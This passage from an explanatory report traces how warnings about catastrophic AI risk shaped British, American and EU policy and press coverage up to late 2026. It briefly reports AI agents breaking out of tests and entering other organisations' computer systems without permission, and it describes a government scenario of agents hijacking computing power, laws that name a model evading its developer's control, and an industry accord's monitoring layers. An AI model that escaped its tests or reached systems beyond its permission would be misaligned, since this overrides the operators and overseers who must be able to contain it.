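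Ord also wanted officials to measure the country's vulnerability to each risk and how quickly the risk could develop, and the committee recommended both. But it credits vulnerability assessments to engineers and infrastructure specialists, and the idea of a risk's "velocity" to researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science. Members may have heard the same points from several people and found them more convincing for that reason.

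The UK Government gave the research groups even less credit. In its reply, it said it had already identified many of the recommended improvements through its own reviews and a report by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending. It had also asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the NSRA, and several hundred people contributed to the wider exercise. The reply names neither the Oxford institute nor the Cambridge centre. Governments like to present reforms as their own, so this omission is weak evidence that the groups had little influence, but the other reviews did take place.

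Covid-19 explains the timing of these changes much better than the work of any research group does. The brief appeared in 2014, and over the next five years the government disbanded its ministerial subcommittee, left its biosecurity strategy largely unimplemented and kept the figure of 100 deaths in its register. After the pandemic, it reversed or began to repair all three within about four years. The Lords committee also came about partly because of the pandemic, as the House's Liaison Committee recommended the inquiry while Covid-19 was exposing the weaknesses in Britain's planning.

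Research groups may still have affected what governments did with that opportunity. Covid-19 gave ministers a reason to prepare for another pandemic, but no particular reason to study AI, asteroids and nuclear war together, as the American law required. The law also defines existential risk in terms of human extinction, which is much closer to the language of Bostrom and Ord than to that of ordinary emergency planning. The American Act is therefore stronger evidence of the research groups' intellectual influence than the British reforms are. It has produced an assessment but, as far as is publicly known, none of the civilian protection that was supposed to follow.

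## How did warnings about AI reach heads of government, and what followed?

In 2022 the British government planned to have existing regulators oversee particular uses of AI with a light touch, without regulating the underlying systems. That November the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. In October 2023 the prime minister spoke publicly about the risk of human extinction from AI.

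In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company stopped, and no government imposed one. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His office said the risks they discussed included existential threats.

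Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

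The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers said they wanted to open up discussion and that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The wording suited that purpose, because someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it, as could a company head who intended to go on building AI, and a government could agree with it without changing anything.

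### Sunak's answer

Sunak replied on 26 October 2023 in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He read out the extinction statement, then told his audience that nobody needed to lose sleep over the danger "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He gave no estimate of the risk. He was acting because so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning about it.

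Sunak also ruled out early legislation, saying Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" because a government could hardly write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. This was Collingridge's dilemma, and he chose to wait while paying for better information. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. He also proposed an international panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bengio agreed to lead it, whereas Stedman had failed to find a prominent scientist to lead a similar panel on biotechnology.

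The plan depended on the companies' cooperation. Sunak said that developers should not be "marking their own homework", but also that they had "trusted the UK with privileged access" to their models. A company could withdraw that access, and the institute had no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

### What a double negative commits a government to

The UK government published several papers on AI risk on the day of the speech. The main one, *Frontier AI*, described catastrophic loss of control as "hypothetical and hotly disputed" and concluded that the risks needed more research regardless of how likely they were.

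*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a supporting paper by the UK Government Office for Science, contains the best-known finding, that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. It adds that many experts saw this as highly unlikely. The Journal (2023) quotes another passage, in which experts speak of a "very low likelihood and few plausible routes". Both official papers carry a notice that they do not represent government policy.

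Taken literally, the finding means only that nobody had shown the probability to be zero, which is true of both a one-in-ten danger and a one-in-a-billion danger. Beckstead and Ord had reached almost the same conclusion in 2014, so nine years of progress in AI had barely changed the claim, although a prime minister was now drawing attention to it.

Officials did describe what a catastrophe would require. An AI system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. They gave no probabilities for these steps, but invented ones show how much room the wording leaves. If each step had a 10% chance once the previous one had happened, the combined chance would be:

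0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

That would get the lowest likelihood score in the British risk assessment. If each of the three steps had a 50% chance, the combined probability would be 12.5%, which is in the second-highest band. An official who accepted the published finding could defend either score.

How a government should respond to such a finding depends on whether regulators must prove danger before acting or developers must prove safety before selling, as drug companies must. "Insufficient evidence to rule out" justifies no restriction in the first case but would keep the product off the market in the second.

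AI companies later adopted a limited version of the stricter rule for themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies acted on this uncertainty because they had decided beforehand what they would do if they couldn't exclude the danger. Sunak's government had made no such decision, so its finding committed it to little beyond further research.

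Officials were also wary of the people issuing the warnings. They wrote that many experts who predicted AGI would arrive soon had a commercial interest in it, and that the appearance of power helped companies attract investment. Estimates for the first AGI among the experts they consulted ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. For the period to 2025, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* predicted the greatest harm from digital threats such as cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images.

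### Bletchley and the new institutes

A week after the speech, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to AISI, the new AI Safety Institute, the Bletchley Declaration has 28 signatories, including the United States and China. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration does not mention extinction and imposes no duty on any company.

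The signatories also agreed to an international review of the science. Separately, eleven governments and the leading companies agreed to work together on safety tests, but China did not join them.

President Joe Biden had already gone further on 30 October 2023, when he issued an executive order whose first principle was that AI "must be safe and secure". Under an existing defence law, the order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Doing that much work would take about 39 days on 30,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. The requirement was legally binding, but it covered only reporting, so a company could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

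The American government announced its own safety institute during the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed. In May 2024, AISI published its first results on the cyber, chemical and biological abilities of leading models, when it had just over 30 technical researchers. At a second summit, in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to say in advance which risks they would consider intolerable, with each company setting its own limits. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

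Such tests give officials direct evidence about the technology, which they lacked in 2014. The tests measure what a model can do, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on who uses the model and what defences they meet. When the institute published its first overall report in December 2025, the UK government stressed that the results were neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risks.

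Bengio's panel published an interim report on 17 May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it. The scientists decided its content, whereas governments approve the climate panel's main summaries line by line. They recommended no policies but described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The point about waiting had already appeared in the 2014 brief.

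### The turn of 2025

The summits' names reflect a change in priorities. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit a year later.

At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. About sixty countries signed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that the text contained too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice.

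Three days after the summit, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on crime and national security, and not on bias or free speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The work of the two bodies changed less than politicians' descriptions of it, since both continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report large models. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes the plan that followed in July, which officials called "Winning the Race", as a roadmap for keeping American leadership in AI. The plan still included tests of frontier models for national security risks, which suggests that the administration had dropped the language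 of extinction but kept part of the concern about weapons and cyber attacks.

In the United States, the turn followed an election. New scientific evidence does not explain it, because Bengio's first full report, published less than two weeks before the Paris summit, found that AI was becoming more capable and that the evidence for some risks was growing. In Britain, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but two years later it had not introduced a bill.

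### How lawmakers chose a number

Legislators who wanted binding rules had to decide which harms were serious enough to regulate. California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

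After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts for advice. They delivered a report, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to the Californian law. Illinois's SB 315 also defines catastrophic risk from AI. The European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024.

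| Law | Harm that counts | Models and companies covered | Main duties and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk": a significant impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society, that can spread at scale | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer shows they pose no such risk | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
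| California SB 53 | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for companies whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines up to $1 million per violation |
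| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours. Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California, the harm must be large enough and a model must contribute to it in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A billion-dollar loss caused by a chatbot's bad financial advice would probably not qualify.

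These definitions set a far lower threshold for "catastrophic" than researchers do. California's is 50 people. The higher threshold for a global catastrophe is 16 million times that, and the million deaths in the survey by Saeri and colleagues is 20,000 times that. The low threshold makes the law easier to use, because a court can count 50 casualties and nobody has to put a price on human survival. But the law puts the death of 50 people and the death of everybody in the same category of risk, and a framework designed to prevent the first may not be enough to prevent the second.

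The figures also look partly arbitrary, because there is no sign that legislators calculated how much damage should count as equal to one casualty. New York's original bill set the threshold at 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which works out to $10 million per casualty, close to the value that American agencies place on preventing a death. California's threshold works out to $20 million per casualty.

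Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer knows it before anyone has tested the model. But it measures the effort that went into a model better than the danger the model poses. British officials wrote in their 2023 discussion paper that, because of better algorithms, the computing power needed for a given level of performance had roughly halved each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take 10²⁵ a little over three years later, and a model trained that way would fall below the American thresholds.

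None of these laws requires a government to approve a model before release. In December 2025 Trump also ordered his attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

### From capability to incidents in 2026

Washington's position softened in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built Mythos, a model with advanced cyber security abilities. Anthropic gave access only to trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies. On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists the order's aims as protecting computer systems from attack, stopping the theft of American technology and developing the country's own AI abilities. The order also promoted innovation and lighter regulation.

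The order led to a framework under which companies could voluntarily let the government review their most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the policy, as did Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but according to Semafor, the White House would not say whether it would publish it. Without the text, outsiders would struggle to judge what participating companies had agreed to.

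Also in the summer of 2026, leading developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of tests and reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. The British government's analysts had imagined something similar in 2023. In one of their five scenarios for 2030, autonomous agents hijacked data and computing power to finish their tasks. The scenario was one plausible future, not a prediction, and in it open-source developers, rather than leading laboratories, built the agents in the late 2020s.

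The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" made the speed of AI development a public issue that July. On 23 September Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers. Any binding resolution by the council would have needed the consent of the United States and China.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not make accidents less likely.

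On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
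- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the other three

The accord goes beyond California's law in one respect, since that law does not make companies hire an outside auditor. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering doing so.

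In other remarks that month, however, Trump played down the need for restraints on AI. By mid-September, according to Axios, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the accord's launch Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. These remarks are compatible with the accord, because none of the four layers requires a company to slow down.

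The accord takes its title from Trump's new name for the technology. On the day he signed it, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Under Trump's usage, the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants could cover an ordinary chatbot. People who warn about the most extreme systems may now need another word for them.

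### October to December 2026

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head and lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. According to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), the group was to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It later took charge of safety talks with the companies, so the officials who check on the accord are also responsible for keeping America ahead.

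Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. Trump then travelled to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and met Xi on 19 November. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Trump said in a speech there that AI was almost entirely positive, with some negative aspects that needed great care, and that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" of it. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

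Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed depend heavily on American officials. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had accepted that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". According to Rediff, the Chinese state news agency's account mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't list any. Neither government is known to have published a text that defines a "major" action or explains how one side could check on the other.

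The two governments continued to compete. Three days before the meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the American Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The tighter controls may affect how fast China can build frontier models more than the talks do, but they are meant to preserve an American lead and do not limit what American companies build.

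On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines:

| Date | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
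| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

The promises have dates, which makes them easier to check, but companies face no penalty for missing one. By February, anyone will be able to ask a company for its auditor's name. Each company will pay its own auditor and choose it a month before the minimum standards are due. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they still saw a need to develop standards for the audits. Without an agreed standard, an auditor can report whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules are good enough.

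At the end of 2026, Trump was also trying to make the new name compulsory outside government. Kommersant's *Трамп потребовал сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным к использованию* reports that he asked the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to require the term "super intelligence". A binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech. Trump was not seeking a legal requirement for AI safety, which he left to companies' promises.

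### What moved governments?

Bostrom, Ord and their colleagues set out the case against relying on luck in 2014, and no minister is known to have responded. The reasoning was much the same in 2023, so it can't explain why the warnings reached heads of government then. By that time, however, millions of people had used ChatGPT.

Arguments influenced what lawmakers wrote. In September 2025, California enacted a law that lists a model evading its developer's control as one of three ways a catastrophe could happen. Developers had not yet disclosed the incidents of 2026, so legislators could have taken the idea from researchers' warnings or laboratory tests, but not from those incidents.

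The models' demonstrated abilities fit the timing better, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 came shortly before the Bletchley summit and Mythos came shortly before Trump's June order. But models also improved throughout 2024 and 2025, when the American and British governments were turning away from talk of safety. More capable models can lead governments to focus either more or less on safety, because they are both more dangerous and more valuable to the country that leads in AI.

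The incidents influenced the accord. Its signatories promised to stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways, something the companies had just admitted had happened. The Bletchley Declaration has no similar clause. But the incidents did not change Trump's view of regulation. They seem to have affected which safeguards the companies promised more than whether the government would enforce them.

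The influence of companies' wishes is the hardest to separate from other influences, because companies build the models, report incidents and issue many of the warnings. Comparing several measures helps a little.

| Measure | Leading companies' position | Similar incidents already public? | Legal duty on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration and British institute, 2023 | In favour | No | No |
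| Biden's order, 2023 | Mostly accepting | No | Yes, until January 2025 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2024 | Many lobbied to weaken them | No | Yes |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Divided, with Anthropic in favour | No | Yes |
| Trump's June order, 2026 | In favour | No | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | Signed by six companies | Yes | No |

The companies gave their clearest support to measures that imposed no legal duty, which suggests that their preferences affected the form of government action more than whether governments acted. But they may have supported voluntary measures partly because they expected compulsory ones otherwise. Six measures are too few to settle the question, especially since laws take years to pass and it is too early to expect any prompted by the 2026 incidents.

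The reasons politicians give in public are only partial evidence of why they acted. Sunak cited the developers' warnings, but in the same speech he said that safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. Records of meetings show who had access, and lgonza's count of ministerial meetings suggests that the companies had far more of it than campaigners did. These records don't show whether the meetings changed any decisions. Drafts of the accord would be better evidence, since they would show whether the government asked for it to be legally binding and the companies removed that provision, or whether nobody asked.

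The Congress that meets in January 2027 will provide another comparison. Its members will face the same companies and know about the same incidents, but a different party will control both houses. If they pass a bill to make the accord's audits legally binding, party control will look more important than it does now. Trump could veto the bill, though, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

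## How have journalists reported the warnings and those who make them?

Most people who have heard these warnings heard them from journalists rather than from policy briefs. Journalists usually report a famous scientist's prediction of disaster, investigate who pays the people giving the warnings, or cover something that has gone wrong.

### Famous scientists

In a 2003 book, Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century. He told a TED audience in 2014 that he had called it *Our Final Century?* and that his British publisher had cut the question mark. The American publisher renamed it *Our Final Hour*.

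In November 2012, Rees and his co-founders announced that CSER would study biotechnology and climate change as well as AI. The BBC's headline was "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied".

On 2 December 2014, the BBC asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about AI while interviewing him about the new software that helped him communicate. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and newspapers around the world repeated the remark. Hawking gave no probability and was not an AI researcher, so his fame explains the coverage better than his evidence does. The BBC also quoted the creator of a chatbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a long time.

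Geoffrey Hinton had much better credentials, because he had helped to invent the methods behind modern AI. On 1 May 2023, the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google and was warning of the dangers. Hinton complained the same day that the article implied he had left to criticise Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He had given up a job to speak freely, which suggests he was sincere. But his expertise in building AI systems did not necessarily mean he knew how likely they were to cause a catastrophe.

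*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a computer-assisted study of news language, found that coverage became more cautious and "even alarmist" after the chatbot's release. A larger share of references to AI also seemed to appear in sentences with quotations and comments. If so, readers were increasingly learning about AI through other people's opinions, though some of those were probably reassuring.

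### One sentence in six articles

Several outlets covered the British government's October 2023 papers on AI within about a day, so their coverage is easy to compare. Editors could build a story on either of two statements in one of the papers, *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023): that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, or that many experts thought one highly unlikely.

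City AM's *No10* had the headline "We can't rule out AI posing 'existential threat' to humanity". The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023) stayed closer to the officials' wording. The two headlines make nearly the same claim, but City AM's sounds like an admission, while The Journal's emphasizes the lack of evidence. The web address of The Journal's article leaves out "to rule out", so anyone who saw only the link might think officials had found little evidence of a threat.

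The BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* led with a different paper and quoted only the experts' doubts about extinction. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) quoted only the officials' failure to rule out extinction. The newspaper's explainer, *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, reported both positions.

Other journalists wrote mainly about Rishi Sunak's speech. Cooke (2023) did not quote the officials' sentence in her GB News article, *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'*. She reported further down that Sunak had told people not to lose sleep over the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the word "terrifying" in the headline.

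| Article | Subject of the headline | Did it report that officials could not rule out the threat? | Did it report that many experts thought the threat unlikely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City AM | Existential threat | Yes | Yes, but as the officials' own view |
| The Journal | Insufficient evidence | Yes | Yes |
| BBC | Cyber attacks | No | Yes |
| The Independent, news story | Extinction | Yes | No |
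| The Independent, explainer | Benefits and risks | Yes | Yes, but without the word "highly" |
| Cooke, GB News | Extinction | No | No |

Some changes in wording were serious. The statement Sunak read out made reducing the risk a priority *alongside* pandemics and nuclear war. The Independent's headline put the risk itself on the "same scale" as those dangers, turning a claim about priorities into a claim about size. LBC's short headline, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), kept the claim about priorities.

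City AM attributed the finding to "No10", although officials had marked the paper as not a statement of government policy. It also reported that experts in the Government Office for Science considered the threat highly unlikely, while the officials had reported only that many experts thought so.

The Journal and The Independent both reported that the Government Office's work drew on British intelligence. The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, mentions intelligence assessments only when describing a separate paper on risks up to 2025. The officials who wrote the sentence about extinction said they relied on published research and consultation with more than 50 experts. Readers could therefore have wrongly concluded that intelligence agencies had found evidence of a threat to humanity.

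The UK government's papers made the journalists' job harder. In the main one, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, officials said they were concentrating on the evidence for risks. *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper*, a forum post, quotes a passage in which "many experts" fear that losing control of advanced AI is a real possibility. The other government paper cites "many experts" who think an existential threat very unlikely. Both statements can be true, but readers can't tell from them how many experts held each view.

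A month later Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the main paper was "a sort of call to arms" and her own office's paper "a piece of honest brokerage" (transcript, *Large language models*, 2023). A journalist with a few hours to read all three papers would have had trouble noticing the difference.

Experts read the papers in different ways too. The Science Media Centre, a British charity, collects scientists' comments for reporters. In its *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Stuart Armstrong found a "bold claim" that AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. He had co-founded a company that works on that problem. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, saw thinking shift away from existential risk towards "more real risks", and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford was relieved by the attention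 to near-term harms. A reporter could have quoted a qualified person in support of either story.

McLean also explained why officials could not make a firmer statement. She told the committee that she could describe in detail how a single case of swine flu might become a pandemic, but that nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps from the present to an AI catastrophe. Without one, journalists could report scenarios and opinions, but not how close any scenario was.

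### Who pays and who gets the jobs

In autumn 2023 the news organisation Politico published two long investigations into the people behind the warnings. Laurie Clarke's article on London appeared on 14 September, and Brendan Bordelon's article on Washington appeared on 13 October. Both traced money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

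Clarke reported that three of the four new partners of the British government's AI taskforce had received money from donors in the movement. One was the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement and had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested in Anthropic and other AI companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had presented a paper on regulating frontier AI to the prime minister's advisers and was about to lend its head of AI policy to the science department for one day a week.

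Clarke concluded from these links that the movement had helped push existential risk up the government's agenda. She noted that as recently as March, a government white paper had described the risk only as high impact, low probability. Critics told her that the government was neglecting bias, privacy and copyright, and that companies might end up shaping their own regulation.

A government spokesperson disputed the movement's influence and said policy also covered the benefits of AI. Open Philanthropy replied that many of the groups it funded wanted strong regulation over the industry's objections. Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, told Clarke that such groups had lobbied governments for years. He doubted that they had become better at it and thought instead that the world had got worse.

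Belfield's explanation fits the timing better. Much of the funding and most of the groups existed well before 2023, so they cannot by themselves explain why the government changed its position within six months. But years of funding may explain why these particular groups had papers and staff ready when ministers became interested.

Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that paid the salaries of technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. More than a dozen of its fellows worked on AI. Each of the three senators leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI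 to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that develop advanced AI.

Think tanks received much larger sums. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million in two months of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. It had given $97 million since 2019 to a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny founded the Georgetown centre, worked in the Biden White House and later became head of RAND. In September 2023 he joined a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Bordelon found an email in which a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, said he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

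Critics concluded from this that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from the harms of existing systems. They also argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on the company's board.

The people named in the story rejected both arguments. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said rules for frontier models would cost the largest companies the most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his charitable work. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing that June, which weakens the claim that the companies and the grant-maker shared a plan.

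Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

Bordelon's evidence of access is strong, but his evidence of influence is much weaker. One senator's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a Senate committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a law about computer chips. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Bordelon did not identify any bill clause that a fellow had written. His clearest sign of an effect was Senator Mitt Romney's remark that testimony from Alstott and others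 had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The testimony impressed Romney, but RAND's experts would probably have testified to Congress without these grants.

A preference for licensing is also poor evidence of a financial motive. The economist Robin Hanson said in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that many effective altruists think it is safer to have a few closely watched companies. Someone with that belief could support the same bill as someone who owned shares in a leading company.

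Other writers repeated the story with more certainty. Four days after Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a *Fortune* newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Alstott's email was private, but Horizon listed many of its fellows on its website. In December, a columnist wrote in Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), "The weirdos have captured Westminster." The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites Clarke's article in arguing that fears about the future had often drawn more attention than the harm companies were already doing.

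Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's White House adviser on AI, had made accusations against Open Philanthropy. The organisation replied that AI had enormous potential but posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. AI Now and Sacks have both complained about the influence of people who warn of catastrophe, although AI Now wants tighter control of AI companies and the Trump administration wanted less regulation.

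Politico's own later reporting also makes "took over Washington" look premature, and the licensing plan did not become law. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a forum post, quotes Politico's account of a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Congressman Ted Lieu, who had said a year earlier that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know the specific harm before legislating.

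### When something has already gone wrong

Journalists sometimes discover the harm themselves. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) points to investigations of a Dutch child benefit scandal and of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict who would reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what defendants did afterwards. The software had rated black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risks almost twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Other researchers disputed ProPublica's measure of fairness, but they could check the same records, which nobody could do for Hawking's prediction.

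Collections of news reports about AI harm can include warnings as well as incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards, which are harms that might happen. The OECD's *UK Government Warns of Major AI Risks in Expert Report* (2023) is the monitor's entry for the October 2023 British discussion paper. The entry follows the OECD's rules, but because the monitor includes warnings like this one, its total number of entries does not measure how much damage AI has done.

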